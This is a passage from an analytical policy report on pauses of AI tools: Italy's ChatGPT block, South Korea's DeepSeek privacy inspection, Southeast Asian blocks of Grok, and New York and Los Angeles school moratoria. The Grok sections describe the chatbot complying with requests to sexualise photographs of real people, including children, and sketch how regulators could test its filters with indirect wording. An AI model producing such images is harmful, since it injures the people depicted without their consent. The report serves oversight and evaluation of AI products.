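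The difference must come from something else, such as the choice of comparison countries, the definition of a beginner or the statistical adjustments. These choices matter a good deal. When Kreitmeir and Raschky did not adjust for countries' differing trends, they found a significant rise in output among Italian users as a whole. The longer study deserves somewhat more weight on the average effect because it covered the whole block. Italian programmers' output probably fell by a few per cent at most, and nobody yet knows whether beginners gained or lost.

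### Substitutes and ways round the block

During the suspension, programmers in Italy could still use GitHub Copilot, a paid program that completes code as somebody types. Kreitmeir and Raschky wrote that the chatbots Claude and Bard were also available, but according to Bonabi and colleagues, Bard reached the EU only in July 2023 and Claude reached Europe in May 2024.

To see whether people had switched to Copilot, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in other languages. Output fell by 5.2 per cent in the supported languages and by 8.5 per cent in the others. The researchers considered these results similar and concluded that few people had switched. The gap could be due to chance, but some switching would also produce a smaller fall in the supported languages.

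Others got round the block. The usual way is to use a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from other EU countries to estimate how often Italians would have searched Google for VPNs without the block. On Monday 3 April, the first working day after the block began, searches were 52 points above that estimate on Google's index, and the effect faded over the next three days. The index is a relative scale, so the figure is not the share of Italians who searched for a VPN.

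The economists also examined Tor, a network that hides where its users are. Use of its bridges, unlisted entry points that are harder for websites to detect, was about 9 per cent higher than expected that week, while use of its ordinary entry points barely changed. Together with the searches, this is good evidence that some Italians tried to get round the block. The economists had no daily data on VPN use, so they could not tell how many people succeeded in reaching ChatGPT. Many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices, so people probably found it easier to get round the block at home than at work. People in other countries seem to get round blocks too. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) reported more use of ChatGPT for science in countries where it is prohibited.

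Bonabi and colleagues tried to rule out any influence of VPNs by looking only at the first week, assuming that few people had one by then. But Google searches for VPNs peaked on the first working day, which suggests that many people had one that week.

Some people kept using ChatGPT through a VPN during the suspension, so the measured effect is smaller than the effect of losing access completely. The estimates therefore understate what ChatGPT was worth to programmers. This is less of a problem for an authority considering a similar pause, because some people would probably get around its block too.

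### Share prices and financial analysts

The largest estimate of the pause's cost comes from the stock market. The working paper *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) matched 228 listed Italian companies with 228 similar ones elsewhere in the EU and in the UK. It classed companies as most exposed to generative AI if they were in industries whose workers do many tasks that ChatGPT could do or speed up. These were information and professional, scientific and technical services. Between 31 March and 28 April, shares of exposed Italian companies did about 9 per cent worse than expected from the comparison. Two other ways of measuring exposure gave similar results. Young and small companies also did worse than old and large ones.

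A loss of 9 per cent is too large to be the value of the work that companies missed. Four weeks is about 8 per cent of a year, so even a company that earned nothing during the block would lose only 8 per cent of one year's profit, and investors usually value a company at many years' profits. Investors may instead have feared that Italy would regulate AI harshly. Bertomeu and colleagues suggested a similar explanation, because the exposed companies' shares did not noticeably recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. But a cause unrelated to ChatGPT could also explain the lack of recovery. The estimate gives large companies more weight, so bad news at one or two of them could have moved it. The researchers did find that exposed companies had not reacted the same way when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italy's debt in August 2022.

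Bertomeu and colleagues found no significant effect on the Italian stock market as a whole. Bertomeu's university, WashU, nonetheless presented the research as proof of wider damage. *A cautionary tale* (2023), a WashU news release, said the ban had reduced companies' productivity, but the researchers had inferred this from share prices rather than measured it.

The working paper's evidence on financial analysts is more convincing. Bertomeu and colleagues used the country codes of analysts' office telephones to identify those working in Italy. They compared these analysts with foreign analysts who followed the same Italian company, so that a change in the company's fortunes would affect both groups. The sample was small, with 177 analysts and 112 companies. During the block, the likelihood that analysts in Italy issued an earnings forecast for a company fell by 10.9 per cent relative to the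 foreign group.

Trading in Italian shares also became more expensive. The bid-ask spread, the gap between a share's buying and selling prices, widened by about 0.03, or one and a half times its standard deviation. It widened less for companies with many foreign investors, who still had access to ChatGPT. The effect is large given that ChatGPT was only four months old.

The peer-reviewed article appeared two years later under a new title. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) again reported that Italian analysts issued fewer forecasts and that spreads widened, and added that forecasts became less accurate. Its summary omits the share-price estimate that had led the working paper's summary, so the 9 per cent figure is best quoted, if at all, as an early working-paper estimate.

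Bertomeu and colleagues also ran analysts' reports through software that detects AI-generated text, and found that Italian analysts used AI less during the block. The number of forecasts fell most among analysts whose earlier reports had looked most like AI writing. Detection software often misjudges a single document, but it can still detect a change across many documents if its errors stay roughly constant. Neither of the earlier teams that studied programmers could observe who was using ChatGPT, so this is the best available evidence that the block reduced AI use at work and most affected the people who had relied on it most.

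### Would a pause cost the same in 2026?

In April 2023, programmers used ChatGPT by typing questions into a browser and copying the answers back by hand. By 2026, AI tools could work directly in a programmer's files and complete long tasks on their own, and many companies had organised their work around them. Losing all these tools for four weeks would probably reduce output by much more than 6 per cent.

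Losing access to one AI tool might disrupt programmers less than it did in 2023, because in 2026 they can switch to a rival chatbot or run a downloaded model. The effect of a pause therefore depends largely on whether it covers a single product, as Italy's did, or every product of the same kind. The finding that beginners did better without ChatGPT is the least likely to hold today. If that effect was real and was caused by wrong answers, it depended on how often the ChatGPT of 2023 made mistakes.

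## DeepSeek in South Korea and Grok in Southeast Asia

Italy's order cut off every ChatGPT user in the country. South Korea's pause in February 2025 was milder. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, stopped offering its chatbot app to new users there, but existing users could keep using it while the country's privacy regulator spent the next ten weeks finding out where the app sent their data. In January 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked another chatbot, Grok, after people had used it to make sexual images of real women and children. All three countries restored access within about three weeks. They relied largely on what Grok's developer told them and published little evidence that anyone had tested the chatbot.

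### A halt to new downloads

DeepSeek launched its app in South Korea on 15 January 2025, and about 50,000 people a day used it in the first month, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). On 31 January, a day after Italy's Garante acted against the company (*Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, 2025), South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission wrote to DeepSeek's head office to ask how it collected and used personal data. The commission also began analysing the app. It soon confirmed some of the faults that journalists had reported, in the privacy policy and in the app's communication with other companies. DeepSeek named an agent in South Korea on 10 February and admitted that it had given too little attention to the country's privacy law when it launched worldwide.

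The commission expected the improvements to take a long time, so it recommended that DeepSeek suspend the service before making them. DeepSeek agreed. The app disappeared from South Korean app stores at 6 pm on Saturday 15 February (Fortune, 2025), and the commission announced the pause the following Monday.

Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App New Downloads Suspended* (2025) quoted the commission's explanation that the measure restricted only new downloads and did not affect existing users or the website. New users could therefore still reach DeepSeek through a browser. The commission asked everyone still using DeepSeek not to type personal information into the chatbot until it had published its results, which was a lot to ask when the chatbot worked just as it had the day before.

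Because the pause was narrow in scope, hardly anyone lost a tool they relied on, and it caused few of the harms that economists looked for in Italy. The narrow scope also left the commission with a working service to inspect.

### What the inspection found

The commission carries out this kind of inquiry, which it calls a preliminary inspection, when it sees a high risk to personal data and wants to check for weaknesses in advance. An earlier inspection of six large AI services, including those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, took about five months, and South Koreans kept using the services during that time. The commission expected to inspect a single company more quickly, and it did. It adopted its findings on 23 April and announced them the next day, 68 days after the downloads stopped. South Korea was the first country to publish the results of an investigation into DeepSeek, according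 to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025).

The main finding was that DeepSeek had sent its South Korean users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without asking the users or mentioning it in its privacy policy. Nam Seok, who led the commission's investigations, pointed out that other chatbots such as ChatGPT also send data abroad. He objected that DeepSeek had done so without telling users or getting their permission.

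The commission estimated that the transfers might have affected around 1.5 million users. This may be an overestimate, because it equals 50,000 daily users multiplied by 30 days. If the commission calculated it that way, it counted someone who used the app every day as 30 users, and the number of different people was much smaller.

One of the Chinese recipients was Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud computing company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek had sent it technical details about users' devices and networks, along with the full text of their prompts. The prompts were the most sensitive part, because people tell chatbots about their health, money and colleagues. DeepSeek replied that it used Volcano's services to fix security weaknesses and improve the app, and that Volcano was a separate legal entity from ByteDance. The commission answered that none of those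 purposes required the prompts, and DeepSeek stopped sending them.

DeepSeek corrected most of the other problems before the commission had finished.

| What the commission found | What DeepSeek did | Date |
|---|---|---|
| It sent users' text to Volcano | Stopped new transfers | 10 April in two reports, 10 March in a third |
| Users could not refuse to have their text used for training | Added an opt-out | 17 March |
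| The privacy policy left out details the law requires, such as how DeepSeek destroys data | Submitted a revised policy | 28 March |
| The policy existed only in Chinese and English | Published a Korean version | 28 April |
| It did not disclose the transfers to four companies abroad | Listed the companies and let users refuse | 28 April |
| It said it took no data from children under 14, but did not check ages | Added an age check | During the inspection |

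The sources in the first row disagree about when the transfers to Volcano ended. Radio Free Asia and Korea JoongAng Daily both gave the date as 10 April, while Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data* put it a month earlier. If April is right, DeepSeek apparently kept sending existing users' text to Volcano for nearly eight weeks after the pause began. If the earlier date is right, it did so for more than three weeks. The pause stopped new people from installing the app but did not stop the practice that most worried the commission. Demanding in February that DeepSeek cut the connection to Volcano would have protected existing users better than halting downloads.

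The commission drew on DeepSeek's documents and on its own technical work, which included a modest system test, monitoring the app's network traffic. *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*, an opinion article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that investigators detected requests the app silently sent to ByteDance's servers. DeepSeek then supplied documents on the transfers.

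The published account relies on the company's word on at least one point. DeepSeek's policy had said that it collected the pattern and rhythm of users' typing, which can help to identify a person. The company told the commission that it had never done so anywhere, and that it had written the clause before deciding which data the service would collect. That is plausible, since companies often write privacy policies to cover more than they do. Inspectors who read only documents would have recorded a practice that may never have existed, and they would have missed the actual transfers.

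The South Korean inspection covered only personal data. It did not assess whether DeepSeek's answers were censored, accurate or safe, which a privacy regulator would have had little reason to examine. A week before the results came out, a US House committee had alleged that DeepSeek altered or suppressed up to 85 per cent of its responses to suit the Chinese Communist Party.

### Two deadlines and a voluntary return

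The commission issued "correction recommendations" where it saw a clear breach of the law. Under these, DeepSeek had to establish a legal basis for sending data abroad, immediately destroy the text it had sent to Volcano, and publish its privacy policy in Korean. The commission issued "improvement recommendations" where a breach was less clear. It asked DeepSeek to find and delete any data from children, tighten security across its systems, appoint a domestic representative, and follow the guidance on AI and personal data that the commission had given other large providers in 2024.

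A correction recommendation is not binding by itself. But if DeepSeek accepted it within 10 days, the law would treat the company as having received a formal corrective order. DeepSeek then had 60 days to report what it had done under both kinds of recommendation, and the commission planned to check at least twice.

None of this determined when the app could return. In February the commission had announced that the service would resume after improvements brought it into line with the law. At his briefing on 24 April, Nam described the arrangement differently. He said the commission had not ordered the suspension. DeepSeek had recognised its own shortcomings and stopped downloads voluntarily, and if it accepted and carried out the corrections, it could decide for itself when to resume. Neither description is false, because the commission had proposed the pause and DeepSeek had carried it out.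 But since the pause was voluntary, DeepSeek could end it without a formal decision from the commission.

Four days later, on 28 April, DeepSeek published its Korean policy, and its app returned to the Apple and Google stores. A supplement for South Korea named the four foreign recipients. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Publishes Korean Privacy Policy... App Downloads Yet to Resume* noted that the policy gave an email address for users who wanted to refuse the transfers. The 10-day deadline for accepting the recommendations had not yet passed, and the report on carrying them out was not due for about two months.

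The commission had not yet confirmed the most important correction, Volcano's deletion of the users' text. An official told The Asia Business Daily that the commission could do so only after receiving the relevant materials. The newspaper described DeepSeek's acceptance of the recommendations as partial.

### What became of the corrections

There is little later evidence on DeepSeek's compliance. Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea* (2025), an entry in a database of regulation, lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025 and refers to DeepSeek's "corrective implementation". That was the day the commission presented the case in the final of a competition for the best examples of proactive public administration. Agencies enter such competitions with work they are proud of, so the listing is weak evidence that DeepSeek completed every correction.

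In December 2025 the commission also reviewed 108 measures that had fallen due in the first half of the year and counted 103 as done, as Asia Business Daily's *Naver, Kakao, Meta and Others Complete Improvements* (2025) reported. That count included organisations that had only submitted a plan. For the second half, Asia Business Daily's *Personal Information Protection Commission* gave 211 out of 222. These high totals suggest that companies usually take the commission's measures seriously, but they don't show whether a cloud company in Beijing deleted a month or more of South Koreans' conversations. The commission would have found that hard to verify, since it had no access to Volcano's servers and copies of a deleted file can remain.

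More specific evidence came in September 2026, from the commission's follow-up on companies whose privacy policies had received poor ratings in its 2025 evaluation. DeepSeek's policy had been rated inadequate, and the commission found that the company answered South Korean users' questions about their data in Chinese, as reported in NewsTomato's *개인정보 문의에 외국어 회신…개보위, 뤼튼·오픈AI 등 개선권고* (2026). DeepSeek's new policy had given users rights that they could exercise by writing to the company, but those rights are less useful to someone who can't read the reply. Tesla's Korean branch answered in English, and the Korean AI company Wrtn did not answer at all. OpenAI referred callers to an email address but did not reply to messages sent there. The commission recommended that all four companies improve.

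Seventeen months after DeepSeek's return in April 2025, the regulator was still checking on the company and finding faults. This is a better record of follow-up than most pauses have produced. It also shows that the app's return rested on written policies and on-screen functions, before anyone knew how well they worked for users.

The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) took a harsher view of DeepSeek's app than South Korea did. On 27 June 2025, it notified Apple and Google that the app was illegal content because it unlawfully transferred users' data to China, and the two companies had to decide promptly whether to block it. South Korea had asked DeepSeek to disclose its transfers and give them a legal basis, but the Berlin commissioner considered the transfers themselves unlawful, so a clearer privacy policy would not have been enough.

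### Three countries block Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI offers Grok free of charge on X, his social network. In 2025 xAI added an image generator with a "spicy" mode for adult content. By early January 2026, users were giving Grok photographs of real people, including children, and asking it to put them in bikinis or sexual poses. Because Grok worked inside X, users could publish the resulting images there.

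Indonesia's communications ministry announced an investigation on 7 January and ordered a block on Grok on 10 January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Indonesia* (2026). Alexander Sabar, the official who supervises digital services, cited initial findings that Grok lacked effective safeguards against making pornographic images from photographs of Indonesian residents. He argued that this risked violating residents' privacy and their rights over their own image. His minister, Meutya Hafid, called sexual deepfakes (realistic fake sexual images, recordings or videos of real people) a serious violation of human rights.

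Malaysia followed on 11 January. *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) reported that the country's communications regulator had already sent notices to X and xAI that month demanding stronger safeguards. The regulator cited repeated misuse of Grok and called the block "preventive and proportionate" while legal and regulatory processes continued. It had therefore not yet established that either company had broken the law. It said Grok would stay blocked until effective safeguards were in place, but it did not define "effective", which left it free to accept or reject almost any improvement.

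The Philippines ordered its block on 15 January, though ContentAsia dated the ban to the 16th. The authorities based their action on a technical assessment by several agencies, led by the country's cybercrime centre and its telecommunications regulator. The published finding summarised the news that people had previously associated Grok with non-consensual sexual images and that this had led other countries, including Indonesia and Malaysia, to act. The statement did not describe the results of any tests the agencies may have run on Grok themselves.

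The three Southeast Asian countries acted under their powers over online content, and this affected what they could ask for. South Korea's privacy commission could demand documents from DeepSeek about data flows, while the Southeast Asian authorities were concerned with images and needed xAI to change what Grok would generate. Because they controlled only network access, they could block the whole service but not a single feature, so people who used Grok to translate or summarise text lost access too.

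### What X and xAI promised, and who checked

xAI made one change before any country blocked Grok. It limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers, which critics considered insufficient. The restriction reduced the number of people who could make such images and probably made them easier to trace, but anyone willing to pay could carry on.

The Philippines was the quickest to restore access, on 21 January. xAI had told the government that it would modify Grok for the local market, with the "total exclusion of pornographic content" (AFP, *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot*, 2026). Renato Paraiso of the cybercrime centre said that his agency had checked xAI's safeguards and was satisfied. He may well have been right, but he did not say what his agency had checked. His statement could mean that it had read a description of a filter or that it had sent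 the filter a few hundred hostile requests, which are very different checks.

Malaysia's regulator met representatives of the companies on the same day to discuss safeguards and Malaysian law. It lifted the block within days, "following confirmation" that the platform had added safety measures. It did not say who had confirmed this or how. According to AFP, Malaysia acted on promises similar to those the Philippines had received.

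Indonesia waited longest to restore access, until 1 February, and was the most open about what it did not yet know. X had committed in writing to stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, stricter internal policies and an incident response procedure, which Marketing-Interactive's *Grok returns to Indonesia after brief regulatory pause* reported as "layered" measures. Sabar called the commitment "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision". His ministry would continuously verify how well the measures worked and block Grok again if it found violations. Indonesia thus left its evaluation until after the pause, and Digital Policy Alert still listed the case as under investigation when access was restored.

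Two of the three authorities reported some form of check before lifting their blocks, and the third postponed its check. None announced a failure rate, the number of test images or the requests it had tried. The public therefore had no figure for how often Grok complied with abusive requests, either in early January or when access was restored.

A basic test would not have been difficult. Officials could have collected photographs from adult volunteers and asked Grok to undress the people in them, using each country's main languages and the indirect wording that users try to get past filters. If Grok still complied with one request in 50, testers would have about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure in 150 independent attempts. Images of children are harder to test because producing them is a crime in most countries, even for a good purpose. For those, officials would have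 had to rely on xAI's own evidence or on milder requests that a working filter should also refuse.

### Findings or promises

The best argument for the Grok blocks is their speed. Indonesia acted three days after announcing its investigation, whereas South Korea took more than two months to publish its findings on DeepSeek. Anyone who used X could see what Grok was producing, so regulators did not need an inspection to establish that its safeguards had failed. Each week of inquiry with Grok still running would have meant more victims.

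Those victims were often people who had never used Grok. The South Korean commission could ask DeepSeek's users to limit their exposure by being careful about what they typed, but a woman can't stop her neighbour from uploading her photograph to Grok. Halting only new downloads would have done very little for her, because the people abusing Grok already had access. A national block protected her only partly, since someone abroad could still use Grok to make an image of her.

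The blocks also gave the authorities bargaining power. Malaysia's regulator had sent notices without getting safeguards that satisfied it, but ten days after the block, the companies' representatives met with it. In the same period, the Associated Press asked xAI for comment and received an automated reply that said "Legacy Media Lies". The company seems to have paid more attention to losing users in three countries than to criticism.

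It is harder to judge how much the blocks changed Grok, because xAI was under pressure elsewhere at the same time. Britain's media regulator had opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10 per cent of X's worldwide revenue, and the EU began its own in late January. Neither blocked access before investigating. Only changes xAI offered for a particular country, such as the version for the Philippines, can reasonably be credited to that country's block.

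South Korea's approach was slower, but it turned suspicion into facts specific enough to act on. In February 2025, many people suspected that DeepSeek sent data to China. By late April, the commission could name four recipients, identify Volcano as the one that had received users' conversations, and explain why Volcano did not need them. Each finding led to a specific demand. Whether DeepSeek has destroyed the text it sent to Volcano is a yes-or-no question, even if the answer is difficult to verify. In the Grok case, "strengthened technical safeguards" could describe almost any change to a filter, so a company could keep that promise while Grok went on producing the images.

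Published findings also help people outside the country. In February 2025 the commission promised to publish its results and a checklist for foreign AI developers, and other privacy regulators could look for the same transfers in their own countries. A private commitment to one ministry helps others much less, because they can't tell what it contains or whether the company has kept it.

The pause contributed less to this knowledge than one might expect, because the commission had begun its analysis two weeks before downloads stopped and had inspected six other AI services without a pause. The pause did limit the number of new users during the inspection, and it may have given DeepSeek a reason to cooperate quickly. DeepSeek made its dated corrections between March and the day it returned. After that, the commission depended on its legal powers and DeepSeek's goodwill, much as the Italian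 authority did when OpenAI's information campaign fell short.

For Grok, a fast block was the better first step, because the harm was visible, continuing and fell on people who could not avoid it. The process for restoring access was weaker. Three weeks was enough time to test whether Grok still undressed people in images on request, and Indonesia had a starting point in the initial findings it used to justify its block. If officials had reached those findings by trying Grok themselves, they could have repeated their requests at the end of January and compared the results before restoring access.

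## School bans in New York and Los Angeles, their reversal and the moratoria of 2026

The two largest school districts in the United States, New York City and Los Angeles, have each paused generative AI twice, first within weeks of ChatGPT's release and again in September 2026. The second time, both acted under pressure from parents and said they would use the school year to work out a lasting policy.

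Districts of this size are better placed than almost anyone to study how chatbots affect learning, because they have thousands of classrooms, years of test scores and the power to decide which pupils get a tool and when. Neither New York nor Los Angeles seems to have tried in 2023. In late November 2026, almost three months into the new pauses, New York was still drawing up an evaluation plan, and Los Angeles had apparently not published one.

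### The first bans

The Los Angeles school district blocked ChatGPT on its networks and devices in December 2022, saying it wanted to protect academic honesty while it assessed the tool's risks and benefits. New York followed in January 2023. Its spokeswoman, Jenna Lyle, cited harm to pupils' learning and doubts about whether the chatbot's answers were safe and accurate. Districts including Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon did the same, according to Mills Rodrigo.

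Even under New York's ban, schools could request access to ChatGPT for their staff or pupils. David Banks, then the schools chancellor, explained in his May 2023 essay *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard* that the district had put the chatbot on its list of restricted websites, alongside YouTube, Netflix and Roblox.

Banks announced the reversal in the same essay, dated 18 May. He considered the early caution justified but wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked how generative AI could help pupils and teachers. He argued that schools should teach the technology because pupils would need to understand it in their working lives. He promised teachers a toolkit, examples of successful use and a place to share what they found.

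By his account, district officials had spent the months in between discussing the technology's potential with tech industry leaders and consulting teachers, many of whom already taught about AI or used it in their own work. The closest thing to a system test in the essay is an exercise at a middle school in Queens, where pupils put questions to ChatGPT and then researched whether its answers were accurate.

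This consultation was rather one-sided. The companies had an interest in the answer, and teachers who have already taken up a new tool are likely to think better of it than those who haven't. They could tell the district what was possible in a good classroom, but not whether pupils across the city would write better or worse after a year with a chatbot. The district could have used the request system to find out, because some schools could have ChatGPT while others went without, but Banks did not mention any comparison between them.

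Los Angeles took a little longer. In August 2023 its superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, said the district was looking into a more permissive policy. In March 2024 the district launched its own AI-assisted learning platform, Ed, but switched off the platform's chatbot within months when AllHere, the company that built it, collapsed. A spokesperson told K-12 Dive that by the 2025–26 school year, pupils aged 13 and over could use approved AI tools once they had taken lessons in digital citizenship and reviewed the district's rules. The district does not appear to have published the assessment of risks and benefits that it announced in December 2022.

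Officials in both cities lifted the block when they changed their minds about what pupils would need. Their judgement may have been sensible, but it did not depend on any finding about ChatGPT, and it left the districts with no measurements to draw on when parents began to object three years later.

Australia lifted its school bans in a more orderly way. Several states, including New South Wales and Queensland, blocked ChatGPT in government schools in early 2023. South Australia did not block it and tested its own chatbot, EdChat, in eight secondary schools. In October 2023, Australia's education ministers agreed on a national framework for generative AI in schools, which opened the way for its use across the country from 2024. The framework sets out principles on matters such as privacy, fairness and accountability, and is not evidence that chatbots help students learn. It gave schools in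 every state the same rules, and the ministers agreed to review it every year.

### Parents push New York into a pause

The New York campaign began in the autumn of 2025, when parents, teachers and pupils formed a coalition to demand a two-year moratorium on AI in classrooms. *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, Haimson's petition to the incoming mayor, Zohran Mamdani, asked the city to sign no new contracts for products that use AI and to pause AI that pupils were already using, including AI inside the curriculum. Lincoln Restler, a City Council member, said dozens of parents had complained to him that their children were learning to read by talking to an AI program.

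New York City Public Schools (2026) at first proposed rules for using AI instead of a pause. Its draft guidance, announced on 24 March 2026, sorted uses of AI into red, yellow and green. According to Mills Rodrigo, almost everything pupils might do with AI was yellow, which left the decision to individual teachers. Even Thomas Sheppard, a parent leader whom the district quoted in support, said the community did not fully understand how AI works or what data it collects.

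In June, 29 of the council's 51 members signed a letter asking for a pause. GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026) summarised their complaint as too little engagement with parents and teachers and too little attention to pupils' privacy. In the letter, they also objected that the draft offered "no measures" of how AI's documented risks would affect learning, basic skills or mental health, News 12 reported. The schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, conceded that the draft had "missed the mark". The district shelved it and stopped buying software over the summer.

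Hidalgo (2026) concluded in *NYC's DOE AI Ban?*, an analysis for the civic technology group BetaNYC, that parents had forced the moratorium, and the order of events supports him. His claim that the March guidelines had restricted nothing is overstated, because Samuels said in September that the rule against teachers using AI for grading dated from March.

Organised opposition therefore triggered the pause in New York, rather than any single accident or discovery. Mamdani justified it by saying he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits pupils in elementary and middle school, apart from research paid for by companies that stood to profit. State Senator Jabari Brisport, a former maths teacher, compared AI with mobile phones, which the state had restricted in schools only after more than a decade of research on their harms. He was glad the city would not wait that long again.

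Brisport's comparison is a good argument for stopping early, but it gives no criterion for starting again. Pupils bear the risk while a district waits for evidence of harm. A district that waits for evidence of benefit would need to get it from elsewhere, because a school system without AI can't produce it.

### What New York's moratorium covers

New York City announced its policy on 2 September, eight days before classes began. *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026) described a one-year moratorium on "student-facing" generative AI, which pupils use themselves, from the city's programme for two-year-olds up to eighth grade, when most pupils are 13. The moratorium covers nearly 600,000 pupils, or two-thirds of those in the school system. The policy also bans companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, in every grade.

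Much of the AI in New York's classrooms had arrived inside software the city had already approved, so the city also chose to disable or discontinue the AI in 38 programs. Ailish Brady, the mayor's senior adviser for education, said they included Amira, a reading tutor, and products from the publisher HMH. If the AI in a product cannot be switched off, schools have to stop using the whole product. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that officials had not named all 38.

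The exceptions are fairly wide. Pupils with disabilities keep the technology in their individual education plans, such as eye-typing software for those who cannot use a keyboard. Pupils learning English keep a translation app, and those on career courses such as computer science may use AI under supervision. Teachers may use AI to plan lessons but not to grade, although three years earlier Banks had cited teachers' experiments in grading papers with it as a promising example.

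In high schools, every pupil takes two 45-minute lessons a year about AI. Up to 50,000 pupils, roughly one in six, can also take part in pilots of five tools, in no more than five classes per school. Quill helps pupils to read closely and support their claims with evidence. Edia coaches them through maths problems step by step. Brisk Teaching gives guided practice on texts or videos chosen by the teacher. Pupils use Playlab for applications built around particular assignments, and Intel's program for projects on problems in their community. Mamdani stressed that none of the five was a chatbot like ChatGPT or Claude.

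### A surprise in Los Angeles

Los Angeles announced its pause on the same day. Parents there had formed a group called Schools Beyond Screens in 2025. According to The Star's *In backlash against tech in schools, parents are winning rollbacks* (2026), some were angry about video games and social media during lessons. Others reported that an AI app had produced sexualised images when fourth graders used it for an assignment on the children's book heroine Pippi Longstocking. In April 2026 the school board voted to limit screens, and in June it unanimously adopted a detailed policy and created a committee on AI.

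That committee first met on 2 September. The LA Local's preview of the meeting still described the rule for pupils aged 13 and over as current policy. At the meeting, two senior administrators told the board members that the district had already blocked generative AI for all pupils on its devices, so parents who had come to demand a moratorium had to rewrite their speeches. *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) reports that the administrators had acted on their own authority, in the spirit of the board's screen-time vote.

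Kelly Gonez, a board member on the committee, had thought the old policy still applied. Her colleague Nick Melvoin did not object to the block but expressed "some discomfort" that the board had not made such a large decision itself. His discomfort was reasonable, because without a public debate, nobody had asked the administrators what they wanted to find out or how they would know when to lift the block.

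| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | Nearly 600,000, up to eighth grade | An estimated 378,000, in all grades |
| What they can't use | Any software at school with generative AI for pupils | Generative AI on devices the district owns |
| High schools | Pilots of five tools for up to 50,000 pupils, and career courses | The same block as for younger pupils |
| Teachers | May use AI to plan lessons, but not to grade | May use AI on district devices |
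| Who will advise | A coalition of pupils, parents, teachers, officials and experts, reporting in April 2027 | A committee of three board members, reporting by the end of the school year |
| Stated end | After one school year, unless the city extends it | The end of the school year, the end of a review, or "further notice" |

Los Angeles officials gave three different accounts of when the district's block would end. They told the board that it would last until further notice, but elsewhere described it as a measure for the current school year. The spokesperson told K-12 Dive that it would last while the district reviewed how pupils used AI in lessons and what safeguards they needed. If the review were unfinished in June 2027, the block would continue until officials lifted it under the first account, expire under the second, and continue until the review was finished under the third.

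### AI at home and in the search box

Most pupils can reach a chatbot without a school laptop. At New York's press conference, a reporter said that pupils were using AI at home to cheat and asked what the city would give teachers to combat it. Samuels replied that schools had been dealing with this for years, according to the official transcript, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026). He said the policy would help teachers learn how to respond, and he hoped it would start conversations among parents, as the phone ban had. He did not announce any tool or rule for homework.

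Los Angeles's chief academic officer told the board committee that the district had no policy on what pupils do with their own devices. Its interim technology chief added that the district could track AI use on a private device if the pupil had logged in to a school account. Pupils could probably avoid this tracking by logging out.

The moratorium can still completely stop AI use that a school assigns, such as a seven-year-old talking to software during reading lessons. It changes much less for a 14-year-old who uses AI to write essays at home. Any study of the pauses will therefore measure the effect of removing AI only from school, much as the Italian studies measured a block that some programmers got round with VPNs.

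Search engines were the larger gap at school. In August 2026 Google switched on its Gemini chatbot for many pupils who used Google Classroom, its software for setting and collecting schoolwork. Google Search also puts an AI-written summary, called AI Overview, above many results. In early November Google said it would turn off Gemini and search for schools by default and let administrators turn each back on. But a school that refused AI would also lose search, because AI and search were "deeply integrated", according to a Google vice president.

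*NYC schools' standoff with Google over AI raises prospect of no search* (Gould, 2026) reports that Mamdani accused Google of using monopoly power to force AI into schools. Kelly Clancy, who campaigns for a total ban, saw a chance for the schools to gradually stop relying on Google. That would take a lot of work because many pupils do their schoolwork on Chromebooks, cheap laptops that run Google's software.

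*How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?* (Yu, 2026) reported that Los Angeles was reviewing the announcement on 10 November. Parents raised the matter at the AI committee's meeting on Friday the 13th, and by Monday the summaries had vanished from pupils' searches. ABC News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026) reported that the district had not announced the change. Campaigners had to collect videos of laptop screens from parents to find out what had happened. The district then called it a temporary suspension to keep pupils' experiences "age-appropriate and safe", but did not say how long it would last.

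For almost eleven weeks after Los Angeles announced a complete block, pupils could still read AI-written answers by typing a question into Google. Zimmer (2026) reported in *Can your child still access Google AI on school devices?* that New York was still using workarounds to block Google's AI in early December and was considering other search engines. In September, Klein (2026) had written in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that such bans were technically very difficult, and events that autumn supported her view.

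The only system test in this dispute also concerned Google's search features, and neither district ran it. *What to Know About Google Turning On Gemini for Schools*, from Common Sense Media, which reviews media and technology for families, reported that AI Overview and Google's AI Mode completed all 180 homework assignments they were given. They also failed in all five categories of severe harm tested, including missed signs of suicide risk, and received the worst possible rating.

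The homework result shows that a pupil could get a search engine to do an assignment, which is not surprising by 2026. It does not show how many pupils do this or how much it harms them. The failures on severe harm are more useful to a district because they are specific faults that Google could fix and testers could recheck.

### What New York plans to measure

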